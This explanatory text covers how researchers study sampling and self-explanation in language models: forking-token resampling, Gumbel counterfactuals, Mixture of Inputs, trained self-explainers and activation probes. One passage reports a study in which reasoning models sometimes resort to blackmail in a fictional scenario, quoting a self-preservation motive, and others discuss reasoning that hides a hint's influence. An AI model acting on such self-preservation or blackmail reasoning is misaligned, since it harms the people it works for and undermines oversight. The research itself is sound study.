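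For a one-word answer, resampling is a slow way to estimate what a log would have recorded exactly. In a long reply, it can also show which earlier word settled the final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that resamples at every token. At position t, the experimenter takes each likely token w, has the model continue many times from it, and records the final answers:

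share of answer A at t = Σ probability(w) × share of continuations after w that end in A

A sudden change in these shares marks a forking point. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B. The model had to find the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 earns a 10% profit. The correct answer is a 3% profit. Partway through its reasoning, the model wrote that it could now calculate the "loss", and at that word the likely answer shifted sharply to a 3% loss.

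By the time the model wrote its final answer, random sampling was unlikely to change it. Someone who saw only the log of the last token would think chance had played almost no part, although it had mattered a great deal when the model sampled the word "loss". If a user asked this model about its answer, it could describe the subtraction accurately without mentioning that the answer depended on that earlier draw.

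With few samples, noise can look like a forking point. If half of all continuations end in a certain answer, an estimate from 20 of them is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and one from 1,000 by about 1.6. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models and found that most apparent jumps disappeared with enough samples. The share of continuations ending in each answer stayed nearly flat or drifted slowly, except at a few sharp forks. Pooling neighbouring positions greatly reduced the number of samples needed, but at the largest forks it gave slightly worse estimates than the raw counts.

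Resampling can also test a stated reason. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some of the reasoning included sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Deleting such a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may write the same idea again later. The study therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, then compared the outcomes.

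Removing sentences about self-preservation in this way had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The written motive therefore contributed little to the choice. A self-preservation motive could still have acted through the activations without being written down, and this test wouldn't detect that.

In another experiment, the researchers took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned the hint. They placed the first few sentences after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices in the reasoning, which continued to steer the model toward the hinted answer after the hint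 was removed. If a user asks such a model which sentence the hint affected, there may therefore be no good answer.

### Keeping the noise and changing the input

When the line about the fitness coach is in the prompt, about three quarters of the "water" replies depend on it. Ordinary reruns can't show which ones, because each rerun comes with new random numbers. The Gumbel-max method keeps the random numbers and changes only the input:

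token = the one with the highest score(i) + noise(i)

Suppose the probabilities with the line are 0.60 for tea, 0.20 for coffee and 0.20 for water, and without it the usual 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The scores are the natural logarithms of these numbers. For one particular reply, the totals might look like this:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.40 | −0.20 | 2.10 | – |
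| Score plus noise, with the line | −0.11 | −1.81 | 0.49 | Water |
| Score plus noise, without the line | 0.04 | −1.59 | −0.90 | Tea |

Without the line, this reply would have been "tea", so the line was one of its causes. If water's noise had been 4.00, the reply would have been "water" with or without the line, and an explanation that named the line as a cause would have been wrong. The method can therefore separate the text's effect on a single reply from the random draw's effect, which none of the experiments on hints could do.

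It needs the original noise, though. If nobody stored it, an experimenter can only sample noise values that would have produced "water". With the line removed, 25% of these samples still give "water" in this example, compared with 5% in a fresh run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* notes that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared. Without the original noise, the experiment can give only a probability that the line mattered to this reply.

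As with a change of temperature, the answer depends on the sampler. A lookup would turn all the remaining replies into coffee, while Gumbel noise would turn most of them into tea. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* justifies its choice of Gumbel noise partly by precedent in research on human decisions. A more practical reason is that, according to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern software for running models samples this way because it is faster on graphics processors. For replies from such software, the method describes what the sampler would actually have done.

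*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* applies the method to a story by Llama 3 8B about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything she loves. Changing her name to Maeve while keeping the same noise produces a story that begins identically, but in which the captain is reunited with a lost love. Because the random numbers were the same, the name must have altered the probabilities enough to change the plot, though few readers would have listed it among the causes of the sad ending. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) instead uses recovered noise to adjust how closely a new text resembles an existing one.

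### Feeding the probabilities back in

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, propose a method called Mixture of Inputs, which keeps the probabilities that the software normally discards. The user still sees "water", but at the next step the network receives a blend of the vectors for all the candidates. The weight of each token i is:

weight(i) = (H × probability(i) + (β + 1 − H) × sampled(i)) ÷ (β + 1)

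Here sampled(i) is 1 for the selected token and 0 for every other token. β is a setting, and a large β favours the selected token. H is the entropy of the distribution divided by its highest possible value, so it runs from 0 when one token has all the probability to 1 when all tokens are equally likely.

With three possible drinks, H is about 0.68. If β is 1, the blend is 68% water, 24% tea and 8% coffee. In a real vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is much larger, so the same three probabilities give an H of only 0.06, and the blend is 97% water, 2% tea and less than 1% coffee.

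Even so, the method improved scores by an average of 1.8 percentage points when Zhuang and colleagues tried it, without any retraining, on four models and four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science. For two of the benchmarks, they reported each method's best settings, which favours Mixture of Inputs because it has one more setting to tune. But scores also rose on the other two, where they fixed the settings in advance. Using the probabilities alone as weights, without the extra weight for the sampled token, usually made the models worse.

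Mixture of Inputs removes one obstacle to a model later reporting that it had nearly written "tea". When a result forms late in the network, few layers remain to work with it. The method feeds the last layer's output into the first layer at the next position, so the whole network can use it.

A 2% share of tea may be too faint for the model to report, though, and a model that hasn't been trained on blends might treat this one as a slightly unusual "water". The benchmarks measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the model can report the tea. An experimenter could test this by replacing the tea in the blend with juice, leaving the visible text unchanged, and asking the model which drink it had nearly named.

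The model still could not recover the draw, since draws of 0.96 and 0.99 produce the same blend. Blending would also create a new way to lose information. If the software deletes the cache and rebuilds it from the transcript, which contains only the word "water", the contribution of "tea" is lost unless someone has also saved the blend's weights.

### Training a model to explain its computation

Training could help a model put into words what its activations already contain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained open models on three kinds of question, and took the correct answers from experiments and not from anyone's opinion of what sounded right:

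- What kind of text activates a given direction in the network? An automated tool had labelled these directions by comparing possible descriptions with the actual activity.
- How would the answer change if someone replaced an activation? The researchers made the replacement, for example by putting an activation from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris.
- How would the answer change without a hint? They ran the model with and without it.

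For the last two, the table shows how often the complete explanation was correct when the model in question was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The training worked, and the model learned to explain itself better than a model from another family could explain it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but their results for the first kind of question suggest that having similar activations may be enough to produce the advantage. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 when it described its own directions. Qwen scored 70 on the same task, but the older Llama-3-8B, whose activations closely match those of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.

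The skill carried over to directions that were not in the training data, and partly to complete activations. For complete activations, the descriptions predicted actual activity with a correlation of 0.50, modestly better than the 0.43 an untrained Llama reached with the best of five attempts. Li and colleagues trained separate explainers for the three kinds of question, so these results don't show that learning one helps with another. In an essay on the approach, Li lists this as an open problem.

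These tasks also differ from a question about "water" in other ways. For the first two kinds of question, the researchers gave the explainer the relevant activation, whereas a chatbot would have to find it in its own cache. The hint question is about what would happen to the most probable answer, which a model might work out by simulating itself. Because the question ignores sampling, training on it also gives the model no practice in recognising when sampling picked a token other than the most probable one.

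A service with logs could supply that practice by asking the model how likely its earlier word had been and rewarding answers that match the record. But a model could do quite well by learning that "water" is a less common answer than "tea", without consulting its earlier state. Li warns about such shortcuts, and adds that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour so much that the original explanations no longer apply. In the experiments, the explainers described the model as it was before this training.

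The greater risk is that explanations become more convincing faster than they become accurate. A trained model misdescribes the effect of a hint about one time in six, and its wrong descriptions look just like its correct ones. A user who used to discount "I wanted something simple" might well believe "Removing the fitness-coach line would have changed my answer to tea". Li and colleagues themselves warn of overreliance and want such explanations checked against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

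### Reading activations from outside

An outside tool can read more than the model's own later positions can, including the last layer and the final scores. Zur and colleagues tried a simple tool of this kind. They used resampling to estimate how likely Llama 3.2 3B was to reach each final answer from every point in its reasoning, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict these estimates. For comparison, they trained another probe on the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it read the same text.

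The error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for a baseline that always named the most common answer. Another model could therefore extract most of the information from the text, but Llama's own activations contained somewhat more about the answers it might still give. The study covered only ten questions, and the two models differ in size and family, so using a model more similar to Llama might have reduced the difference.

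Language models can also be trained as outside readers that answer questions about another model's activations in sentences. Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 that did this, and larger versions that followed in 2025 and 2026. These readers have no earlier answer of their own to stay consistent with. But they also generate explanations by predicting text, so they can confabulate, and they first have to learn how the other model represents things. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B was much worse than Llama-3.1-8B at describing the 8B model's activations, though it improved a great deal when the researchers first taught it to translate them into its own.

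Li argues that a model that explains itself is more convenient than a separate tool, which might undermine trust in the chatbot by contradicting it. But that contradiction would be useful to someone who wants to know why the reply was "water". If the model's explanation is that it preferred water, and a probe indicates that it leaned towards tea, the user has a reason to doubt the explanation that they couldn't have got from the conversation alone.
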